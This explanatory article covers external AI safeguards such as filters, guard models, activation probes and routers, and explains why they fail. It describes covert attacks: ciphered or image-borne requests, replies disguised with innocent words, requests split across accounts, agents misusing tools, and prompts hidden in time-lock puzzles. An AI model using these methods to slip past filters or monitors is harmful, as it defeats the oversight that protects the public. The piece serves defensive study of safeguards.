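# Fragility of external AI safeguards: covert attacks and single points of failure

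## What are external safeguards, and why are they placed outside the model?

An external safeguard is a protection that runs outside an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold everything the model has learned. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer who does not want the model to help with nerve agents can train the weights so that the model refuses. The developer can also leave the weights alone and add an external safeguard, a separate program between the user and the model that checks the messages between them and blocks dangerous content. Companies sell such programs as guardrails, content filters, moderation tools or safety classifiers.

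### The path of a request

Suppose a laboratory manager asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools, such as a file store or an email account) to read the safety sheets in a shared folder and email a summary to a colleague. Microsoft's Foundry, a cloud service for running models and agents, lets filters check such a job at four points, which are reasonably representative of a typical system.

An input filter checks each prompt before the model processes it. The filter is usually a classifier that scores the text for likely harm, and ordinary code compares the score with a threshold. The code sends prompts that score below the threshold to the model and typically blocks those that score above it. For a model without tools, Microsoft also lets customers attach a warning label to a high-scoring prompt and let it through.

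The model now needs the folder, so it produces a tool call, which is text that names the tool and the data to send to it. A filter can check the call before anything leaves the system, and can check the tool's response before the model reads it. The second check matters because the files may contain text that nobody in the conversation wrote. On Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, the automated checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that a document can therefore trigger a block on its own.

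The agent may repeat this loop many times. When it writes its final reply, an output filter checks the text before the user sees it. Some output filters wait for the whole reply, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic that scores the reply in small batches while the model is still writing. This filter reads the reply together with the prompt and can stop it partway.

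Real systems often have gaps in this chain. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call input filters the first line of defence and output filters the last. They examined six open-source agents, including three coding agents, and none of the coding agents had an input filter. Those agents relied on restricting what the model could do and asking the user for approval.

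The subject has a small vocabulary of its own, mostly about the ways this chain can break.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | A separate, usually smaller, model that serves as a filter | A small model reads every prompt on its way to a much larger one. |
| Miss rate | The share of harmful items a safeguard lets through | Five of 100 harmful requests get past the filter, a miss rate of 5%. |
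| False-positive rate | The share of harmless items a safeguard flags | The filter stops one homework question in 200, a rate of 0.5%. |
| Fail-open | When the safeguard stops working, requests continue unchecked | The filter's server crashes and the chatbot goes on answering. |
| Fail-closed | When the safeguard stops working, the system refuses requests | The filter's server crashes and every user gets an error message. |
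| Single point of failure | A component whose failure alone defeats the protection of the whole system | One input filter guards a model that has no trained refusals. |
| Defence in depth | Several protections, arranged so that harm requires all of them to fail | A dangerous request must get past an input filter, the model's own refusal and an output filter. |
| Common-cause failure | One cause makes several protections fail together | The input and output filters share a server, and it loses power. |
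| Covert attack | A harmful request or reply that looks harmless to the safeguard while the model or the user still understands it | A question about a poison reads, to the filter, like small talk. |
| Universal jailbreak | One method that defeats a system's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain | The same trick gets answers to six of eight test questions on chemical weapons. |
| Adaptive attacker | An attacker who studies a defence and adjusts to it | Someone notes which requests the filter stops and changes the next one accordingly. |

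### Inside or outside

Internal protections are in the model's weights. They include trained refusal and ignorance, where the model never learned the dangerous material. A rough way to tell them apart from external safeguards is to copy the weights to another computer and run the model there. Any protection that remains is internal.

The test is useful for cases that look mixed, such as activation probes. An activation probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that reads the model's internal numerical states (its activations) while the model works. It counts as external because it is separate from the model's weights. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built around Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, outside code sends the exchange to a guard model, combines the two scores (weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the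 guard model) and refuses if the combined score is too high. None of this changes the weights of Sonnet 4.5, so a thief who copied them would have a model that computes the same activations but has no probe to read them and no outside code to block the reply.

Routers are harder to categorize as external or internal. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5 instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Opus 5 is less capable in biology and so cannot help a malicious user as much. The switch is external, but Opus 5's limited knowledge and trained refusals are internal. Opus 5 also has its own filters, but all these protections apply only if the classifier flags the request. Otherwise, Fable 5 answers it.

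### Why developers build outside the model

One reason to place safeguards outside the model is that training it to refuse harmful queries has not proved reliable enough on its own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this limitation of current training methods as Google DeepMind's starting point.

Filters are also quicker to change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests then fell back to the weaker model. Starting with a very broad classifier let the company release Fable 5 before this work was done. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months until the filter was good.

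A safeguard outside the model can be tested separately from it. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters of three cloud platforms. It used the same language model behind each and tested the input and output filters separately, so any difference in what the input filters blocked had to come from the filters. At their strictest settings, the three input filters blocked 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts. (The results date from before March 2025, and the company sells AI security products.) The output filters were harder to isolate because the model often refused by itself, leaving them nothing to catch. Routers can invalidate an audit altogether. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell whether the strong model or a weaker one had answered them.

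Many organisations that deploy a model cannot alter it, because they rent access and can only send text in and get text back. They also cannot use activation probes, because they cannot see the model's activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026), which is otherwise critical of external filters, concedes that such a filter is the best anyone can do with this kind of access.

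These are good reasons, but they assume that the filter receives the same content as the model, interprets it about as well as the model does, and is running. Trained refusal does not depend on these assumptions.

Ordinary configuration can break the assumption that a safeguard sees everything it is supposed to check. Microsoft's guardrails do not cover audio models such as Whisper, and they scan an agent's tool calls only if the customer has set up controls at those points. An agent's own guardrail overrides that of the underlying model, so a customer who carefully configured the model may find that the agent runs with fewer checks. These gaps are not malfunctions, but they fall short of what Kim and colleagues call complete mediation, an old computer security rule that every access to something sensitive must pass a check.

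Guard models are usually much smaller than the models they guard, to save money, so they may not be able to follow everything the larger models can. Khatri and colleagues add that guard models have access only to the guarded model's inputs and outputs, as the attacker does, so the defender has no information advantage.

An external filter is a program on a server, and it can crash, time out or be dropped from a configuration file. The system then blocks requests if it was built to fail closed, or lets them through unfiltered if it was built to fail open. Trained refusal may be weak, but it can't drop out in this way because it is part of the weights the model uses to produce every answer.

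### The arithmetic of rare harm

Even a filter that sees, understands and runs has a problem with numbers. Take a service that handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which sounds excellent. It catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900, which is about 5,000. The share of flags that are correct is

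95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

or roughly one flag in 54. More generally, if a share h of requests is harmful, the miss rate is m and the false-positive rate is f, the correct share of flags is h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]. When h is tiny, f decides almost everything. A perfect filter for harm, with no misses at all, would raise the correct share only to 2.0%. To make half the flags correct, the operator would have to bring false positives down to about one in 10,500 harmless requests, some fifty times fewer than now.

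Security engineers have long known that when attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated the effect for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He imagined a site with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he thought nobody would bother to check them.

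Test scores hide the problem because test sets tend to contain a much larger share of harmful items than real traffic does. If half the items in a test set were harmful, more than 99% of the example filter's flags would be correct. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates its results for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of items are harmful, while the example here assumes 0.01%.

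If each of the 5,000 wrong flags a day leads to a refusal, the operator annoys 5,000 people with ordinary questions to stop 95 requests that it may never be able to confirm were dangerous. The operator can raise the threshold for flagging, but the filter then misses many more harmful requests. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, starts from the premise that deployed filters often need false-positive rates below 1%. It tested a safety classifier that reasons in words before it decides. Averaged over several test sets, the classifier caught 76.9% of harmful items at its default threshold but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When false positives were limited to 1%, it caught only 13.8% of harmful items. A version that answered without reasoning caught 40.0% at the same limit, so it still missed most of them.

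Google DeepMind wrote the preference into its mathematics. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, on the ground that attacks are very rare. (Harmless questions about computer security, which resemble attacks, got less weight than a miss, so the leniency was mainly for everyone else.)

The rarity of harmful requests is also a reason to use cheap filters, since 99.99% of the checking in the example is done on harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring all traffic with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier system, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The usual way to reduce the cost is a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks everything and an expensive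 one checks only what the cheap one flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran their cascade on live traffic for a month in a trial known as a shadow deployment. The cheap filter, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive guard model, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million requests, the guard model would check 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. If only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of those refusals would be wrong. The cascade also depends on the probe's accuracy, because a harmful exchange that the probe scores low never reaches the guard model.

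Operators do not always give in to this pressure. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing* describes the checks on Fable 5 as deliberately conservative and tuned first for robustness, even though they interrupt some harmless technical work. The company judged that a single miss in biology could be catastrophic, which makes false positives easier to justify. The router also makes them easier to accept, because a false positive usually gives the user a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Even so, by August 2026 Anthropic had narrowed the biology filter so that people asking about their lab results would stop setting it off.

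## How can a harmful exchange look harmless to a filter?

A covert attack exploits one of three gaps in what the filter can detect. In an understanding gap, the model can interpret something that the filter cannot. In a coverage gap, the filter receives only part of what the model receives. In a context gap, each request is harmless by itself, but the requests are harmful in combination or the user wants the answers for a harmful purpose.

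Suppose a school lets pupils use a maths chatbot during a take-home exam. The chatbot may explain methods and do sums, but it must not solve question 7, which asks what area of a warehouse wall needs painting. The wall measures 24 metres by 17, and each of its four windows takes up 24 square metres, so the answer is 408 − 96 = 312 square metres. An input filter checks the pupils' messages for question 7, and an output filter checks the chatbot's replies for its solution.

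| What the pupil does | What the input filter sees | What the output filter sees | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types out question 7 | The exam question | Nothing, because the chatbot never replies | The input filter |
| Turns the question into a riddle that the chatbot can solve and the filter cannot | A riddle | "The painted area is 312 square metres." | The output filter |
| Uploads a photo of the question and types "Please help with this" | Four harmless words | "The painted area is 312 square metres." | The output filter |
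| Asks the riddle and wants the answer as a story about a farmer | A riddle | "The farmer has 312 sheep." | A filter that reads both messages together and can solve the riddle |
| Asks for 24 × 17, later asks for 4 × 24, and subtracts on paper | Two sums | 408 and 96 | A record of everything the pupil has asked |

The output filter stops the plain riddle and the photo because the answer to a disguised question is often undisguised. It misses the farmer example, where the meaning of the sheep depends on the riddle, and the two sums, where 312 never appears.

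### Messages the filter cannot interpret

A disguised message may get through because the guard model couldn't read it, which is plausible given how small most guard models are, or because the guard read it and still judged it safe. These failures need different fixes. More training on which messages to block can improve the guard's judgement, but it won't help if the guard can't work out what the message means.

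In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these failures apart in two freely available guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe on each guard's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then applied it, without retraining, to the guard's activations on disguised versions of the prompts. If the probe could still pick out the harmful ones, the activations contained the hidden content, whatever the guard's verdict.

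The probe at first seemed to work on 17 of 19 disguises for one guard and 12 of 19 for the other, but the harmful prompts differed in length from the harmless ones, and the probe could score well on length alone. Correcting for this cut the counts to 6 and 7, and further checks left at most four for each guard. With one light disguise, which changes only the surface of the text, the guards detected the harmful content but passed it anyway in 8 and 7 prompts out of 100. With real ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100, and the probe couldn't establish whether either had detected the harmful content. So poor judgement explains some of what looks like an understanding gap, but how much is not yet known.

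Defenders usually respond by normalising the input, or converting a message to plain text before the guard reads it. Zhang and colleagues report that DecipherGuard, a 2025 system built on this idea, restored much of the performance that guards lost on encoded prompts. But the operator has to recognise each disguise and know how to undo it, and has to run the check even on messages that contain no disguise. The school would need a program that solves riddles about as well as the chatbot does, which would mean paying for a second chatbot. Even that would miss some disguises, since there is a proof that no filter much faster than its model can catch them all.

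A cruder defence is to block anything that looks encoded. The two guards almost never did this on the disguises where the researchers could check. A school could probably do it without much disruption, because few pupils need to send a maths chatbot a cipher, but a service for programmers would block a lot of ordinary work.

### Content that never reaches the filter

The photo in the school example gets past the input filter even though anyone could read it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested real guards on 100 harmful requests, each presented as text and as a picture of the same words. WildGuard blocked 100 of the text versions and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. Both accept only text, so the images never reached them, and they blocked none of the pictures, harmful or harmless. A guard that accepts both images and text blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in each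 format.

How much this matters depends on the model behind the filter. Pixtral 12B, an open model, gave harmful answers to 60% of the picture requests with no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that accepts images. A more cautious model can hide a guard's failure. In a test with another open model, the system with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 picture requests, but all 91 refusals came from the model rather than the guard.

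Length can open the same gap, because guards often score a long input in separate pieces while the model reads it whole (*Prompt Overflow*, 2026). Language can too, if an operator puts a filter built for English in front of a model that also answers in Welsh. Conversation history is a particularly common omission. If the school's input filter reads only the latest message, a pupil who has been discussing question 6 can type "and the next one?", and the filter will find nothing harmful in it. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for long conversations, gives this missing history as the reason filters that judge each message separately do badly when harmful intent builds up gradually.

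The obvious fix is to give the filter everything the model receives, but there are many inputs, and each one added makes the filter slower and more expensive to run. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where an attacker can put content: the standing instructions to the model, earlier messages, the current prompt, tool descriptions and results, and follow-up messages.

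More context can also make the filter worse. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guards on prompts with and without added reference documents, like those many chatbots look up before they answer. The documents changed the input guards' verdicts in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the guard, and most of the changes were from right to wrong. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agents' work sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop. An operator who extends a filter from single messages to whole conversations therefore has to test it again on conversations as long as the real ones.

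A filter can also check a reply too late. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that reads the whole conversation for signs of escalation, but it evaluates each reply only after the user has received it and uses the result in its decision on the next turn. The paper's justification is that one partly helpful reply rarely does serious harm. That may be true of a long technical project, but the pupil at the school needs only one reply.

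### Replies that hide the harm

Cunningham and colleagues found that testers combined covert inputs and covert outputs against Anthropic's earlier filters. The testers scattered a harmful request through harmless text to get it past the input filter, then had the model disguise its reply, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words. Some of these replies made no sense without the prompt, so an output filter that reads only the reply can lack the context it needs to recognize the harm.

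Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. Testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as in the older system, though some of the improvement may have come from the larger model the new filter used to check replies. The new filter needed about 50% more computing. Anthropic later cut the computing needed by a factor of 5.4, using newer models, a more efficient setup and a cascade that sent only about a tenth of traffic to the more compute-intensive filter.

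Disguises also cause a problem for attackers, because they can make the model's answers less accurate. The same researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised replies. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Either drop is a problem for an attacker who wants reliable instructions for something dangerous, but the difference between them suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

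Attackers can make a disguise work better by training the model to use it. Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that people with fine-tuning access (permission to train a provider's model further on their own examples) could teach it to communicate covertly. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) found this still possible against Anthropic's newer classifiers, which flag encrypted-looking text even when they cannot decode it. Researchers have trained activation probes to detect enciphered material in fine-tuning data, so that a provider could reject it before the model learns from it.

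None of this helps with a reply that isn't disguised. If a pupil asks how to find the area of a wall with windows in it, the chatbot explains, as the school intended. The explanation is a problem only because this pupil is working on question 7. A filter could check the prompt and the reply together, interpret both correctly and still find nothing wrong.

In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, leaving one person dead and seven injured. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that he asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people have innocent reasons to ask either question, and a filter could stop such answers only by blocking the subject for everyone. Even much narrower filters block some harmless questions. In one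 test by Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers* blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry-related questions that the model had not refused.

### Harm spread over several requests

In a decomposition attack, a user asks several harmless questions and combines the answers into something harmful, much as a pupil might ask for two sums and subtract one from the other on paper. A better filter for single messages would not help, because no single message is harmful.

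Brown and colleagues tested this with biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly, but 48.3% of the smaller questions made from them. The filter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 at telling fragments of dangerous questions from fragments of acceptable ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76, which is still poor for a filter that has to run on millions of harmless messages.

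The defender can instead judge each user across many prompts. The researchers' monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and gave them to a guard model to assess together. It kept the most suspicious prompts rather than the most recent because an attacker can hide a few harmful requests among many innocent ones. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large guard model but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one, so the operator has to pay for a large model to get the bigger improvement. Adding innocent requests still helped attackers to some extent, and a user with enough of them could considerably raise the monitor's false positives.

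A filter with a longer memory can also help honest users. *TwinGate* (2026) cites evidence that filters with no memory miss harm spread over several requests and wrongly flag legitimate work that takes many steps. But to give a filter memory, the operator has to record what people ask, which is a real loss of privacy, and the record is useful only if each person uses only one account.

An attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, ask them from separate accounts, and combine the answers elsewhere. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if the service cannot link the accounts, its records can be identical whether or not such an attack took place. When they are identical, no analysis of the records can tell the two cases apart.

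They also measured how serious this problem is, using 91 computer-security tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. Monitors were allowed to refuse at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of other traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the monitors, every monitor that kept within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. When the researchers tuned the thresholds on these same tasks, they could stop every attack only by refusing about 65% of those harmless requests. The traffic was artificial, and it is unknown how often real users ask for the same pieces. The result is still bleak, especially because the monitors that failed included an adapted form of TwinGate, which two of the same researchers had helped to design.

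The remaining option is to get evidence from outside the requests. A service can verify identities, make new accounts expensive or control what users do with the answers. A school issues its own accounts, and its staff know which students spend time together. The operator of a public chatbot would have to ask users for identification or payment, and some people with good reasons for privacy would stop using it.

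### Why agents make the context gap wider

With an agent, the harmless pieces can be actions as well as questions. Say the school's chatbot becomes an agent that also helps teachers with marking, so it is allowed to read the staff folder, make documents and send email. A pupil asks it to turn this week's maths files into a revision pack and email it to the class. The agent does so, and if the marking scheme was among the files, every pupil now has the answer to question 7, though no chat message or reply contained it. A filter that only checked whether each tool call was permitted would have approved them all.

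Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, say that guardrails in general assume harm will be visible in a single prompt or reply. But an agent with memory can combine material it stored earlier with a harmless new prompt and arrive at a dangerous plan, as *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes. These problems deserve more attention than researchers have given them. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers for *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* and found that only 4.7% dealt with what agents do, such as misusing tools, while 66% dealt with what agents take in.

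In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against thirty targets around the world. A program outside Claude divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that pieces together related requests while an attack is still going on. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from all other accounts. A language model reads the related requests only when one looks suspicious enough or enough evidence has built up across the group. In tests on simulated attacks spread over many accounts, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of them. The new monitor detected attacks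 about 30% earlier than ordinary monitors did, with almost no added delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Sun and colleagues, who tested an adapted version of the same design and found that, within their limits on false alarms, it stopped no attacks. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions, so requests from the same attack would tend to resemble one another more than they resembled the other traffic. Sun and colleagues added innocent users who wanted the same pieces as the attacker, which makes grouping similar requests much less effective. The school is in this second situation, since half the class might ask for 24 × 17 on any given evening.

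## Could a better filter catch every covert request?

The school could keep improving its filter, but each addition would close only a gap that somebody has already found. Closing the undiscovered gaps would require a guarantee against every possible disguise. Several groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can provide that guarantee, and how much their proofs matter to a real operator depends on those assumptions.

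### Judging a text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguished rules about wording from rules about meaning. A filter can easily check whether a reply contains "312". But operators usually care about meaning. The school, for example, wants to block any reply that solves question 7, however the chatbot phrases it.

Rules about meaning are especially hard to apply to code. Suppose a chatbot writes a program and the filter has to decide whether the program would do something forbidden. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no general method can answer such questions correctly for every program, which makes the problem "undecidable". The theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not technically apply to real ones, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard.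 *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) says that a filter that is itself a language model faces the same kind of limit, but adds that this does not make guardrails ineffective.

Glukhov and colleagues give another argument, which holds even for texts of limited length. Suppose the chatbot can rewrite its reply by any rule the pupil gives it, and the pupil can undo the rule at home. The farmer with 312 sheep was a reply of this kind. A filter that should block a text should also block every rewriting that the pupil can turn back into it. But any innocent sentence could be a rewriting of a forbidden one under some rule, and the filter has no information about which rules the pupil knows. If it applied this principle consistently, it would have to block everything or allow everything.

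That conclusion is much more extreme than practice supports. A pupil needs a rule that the chatbot can follow, and the researchers note that models of the time often made mistakes with such rules unless they could run code. Models have improved since, so this limitation is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

Users can also assemble a forbidden text from permitted pieces, as the pupil did with the two sums. Glukhov and colleagues considered the extreme case of a chatbot that is allowed only two different replies, such as "yes" and "no". A pupil who asks whether the answer to question 7 is above 255, and keeps halving the range, will reach the answer, 312, in nine questions. A filter on the replies could prevent this only by allowing a single reply to everything. A filter on the pupil's questions has a better chance, since all nine are plainly about question 7.

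Assembling the pieces usually takes knowledge as well. A chatbot that will produce any letter of the alphabet on request is no use to someone who doesn't know which letters to ask for. The researchers concluded that operators should treat filtering as a computer security problem, where nobody expects perfect detection and operators also control who can access what.

### Time-lock puzzles

The rewriting argument applies only when the user and the model share a rule that the filter doesn't know. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, removed that requirement. In their version, the filter could uncover the hidden request by the same method as the model, but it doesn't have enough time to do so.

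They used time-lock puzzles, which anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) designed these puzzles to "send information into the future".

The maker of a puzzle picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N. The solver starts with a number, say 2, squares it, divides by N and keeps the remainder. The solver then squares the remainder, and so on, t times in all. The answer is

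2^(2^t) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one.

The maker has a shortcut. If p = 7, q = 11 and t = 10, then N = 77. Starting from 2, the solver squares ten times (4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16) and gets 16. The maker calculates (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 and divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, leaving a remainder of 4. By Euler's theorem, 2^4 and 2^1,024 leave the same remainder after division by 77, so the answer is 2^4 = 16.

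Factoring 77 is easy, but when N is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find p and q, or to skip the squarings without them. Decades of experience support the assumption that no practical way exists, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that it is unproven. A large enough quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle, though cryptographers have proposed others that might resist such an attack.

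Suppose a filter has time for 1,000 squarings per message and the model behind it has time for 1,000,000. Someone locks a harmful request in a puzzle that takes 100,000 squarings to open. The model can open it in a tenth of its time, but the filter can complete only 1% of the squarings, which reveals none of the request.

The filter might still detect the puzzle, since a long string of random digits is an odd thing to send a maths chatbot. Ball and colleagues therefore hid the puzzle in the wording of what reads like an ordinary, polite question about triangles. Anyone who writes a message makes arbitrary choices, such as "hi" or "hello", and the puzzle's digits can determine those choices. A filter without enough time cannot distinguish them from random ones.

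### What the theorems rule out

Ball and colleagues define a prompt filter as a program that reads each prompt and passes or rejects it. Its designers may train it on data and on the model's answers to test prompts, but it has no access to the model's weights when it runs. It must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, because otherwise a filter that rejected everything would count as perfect. An input filter is efficient if it runs much faster than the model. Two kinds of message are computationally indistinguishable if no program within a given time limit can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing, even if a program with unlimited time could.

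The input theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts such that the model gives harmful answers to them and no efficient filter can distinguish them from the innocent ones.

The proof works by contradiction. It supposes that an efficient filter could catch the disguised prompts and let the innocent ones through. Someone who wanted to know whether a string of digits was a puzzle or random noise could then write a message around the digits and give it to the filter. If the filter rejected the message, the digits were probably a puzzle. The filter would have revealed something about a 100,000-step puzzle in 1,000 steps, contradicting the assumption that nobody can do this. Cryptographers call such an argument a reduction, because it turns success at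 one task into success at another. More training data therefore cannot fix the filter, since catching these prompts would require a faster way to solve the puzzles.

The output theorem covers filters that read the prompt and the reply together, including filters that run for longer than the model but not long enough to break the cryptography. Under the same assumption, for every model and every prompt there exist a second model, about as fast as the first, and a measure of harm. The second model's replies are harmful by that measure, yet no such filter can distinguish them from the first model's replies to the prompt. The hidden puzzle is now far too long for the filter or the model to solve, and the harm appears only when the outside world, which has more time than either, solves it.

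This result is stronger, but its measure of harm is part of the construction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the measure depends only on the reply, while the filter also receives the prompt. The school's problem is different, because anyone can check whether a reply contains the answer to question 7. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with replies such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client, where the harm may take a long time to appear.

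### Does this apply to a real chatbot?

The input theorem proves that vulnerable models exist, but not that the school has one. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, makes this explicit. The proof builds a new, vulnerable model around an honest one. The new model checks every prompt for a puzzle, solves any it finds and obeys the instructions inside. On innocent prompts, it almost always behaves exactly as the honest model would.

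Ball and colleagues reply that someone who imposes a filter from outside cannot look inside the model, so the filter has to work for every model, and one counterexample shows that it won't. That is a good argument against a regulator certifying one filter for all models, and the researchers therefore want auditors to have access to models' weights. It is less persuasive for a school with one known chatbot, which only needs a filter that works for that chatbot.

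In the earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) admit that their model may seem contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, that people regarded as a theoretical edge case until attackers used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. But those programs already contained the flaw, whereas somebody would have to build a flaw into the AI model, or training would have to produce one by chance.

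Critics find the second possibility hard to believe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) summarizes their objection to some related proofs as "SGD is not a cryptographer". Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts a model's weights during training, and it seems unlikely to produce advanced cryptography by accident.

A better filter may not need to catch every covert request. Chatbots follow instructions, including instructions to solve a puzzle and act on the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that researchers got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by hiding requests in a puzzle that the models could solve and their filters could not. The researchers used no real cryptography, however, so a better filter could probably have caught that disguise. The result is good evidence that attackers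 can exploit the gap between what a filter and a model can decipher, but much weaker evidence that defenders cannot narrow it.

Ball and colleagues' own experiments add only a little to this. When they disguised known jailbreak prompts, the share that Llama Guard 2 let through rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the disguise. Their other guard, ShieldGemma, let through 79% of the undisguised prompts, so the theorem isn't needed to explain its poor performance.

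Whether the formal theorem applies also depends on how much less computation the filter has than the model. If the model has time for about t steps, the theorem covers filters with far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a number below 1 that the proof does not specify. If ε were 0.5, t^ε would be 1,000 for a model with 1,000,000 steps, and the theorem would not cover a filter with 100,000. Ball and colleagues observe that Llama Guard 4, with around 12 billion parameters, is significantly smaller than GPT-5, but a filter that does a fiftieth of the model's work could still fall outside the formal guarantee. If the squarings really have no shortcut, the same argument would cover filters much closer to the model in strength.

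### What the ways out cost

The input theorem doesn't cover a filter that has as much time as the model. The school could buy a second chatbot as good as the first and have it check every message for hidden requests. Google DeepMind estimates that this could double the cost of the service. A cascade wouldn't help against these disguises, because the theorem applies to its cheap first filter. The second chatbot would have to work through every message in full, and pupils would have to wait while it did, because extra computers can't speed up the squarings.

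Marinov and Fitzgerald give two reasons to think that a filter that catches every covert request would be pointless. Anyone who had it could use it in place of the untrusted model, and someone would still have to make the filter trustworthy, which is the original problem. Neither reason seems decisive to me for operators in general.

A filter that can only pass or block a message can do less damage than a program that writes essays and sends email, and developers may find it easier to train for that one job. A more serious worry is that attackers could design inputs to fool the filter itself.

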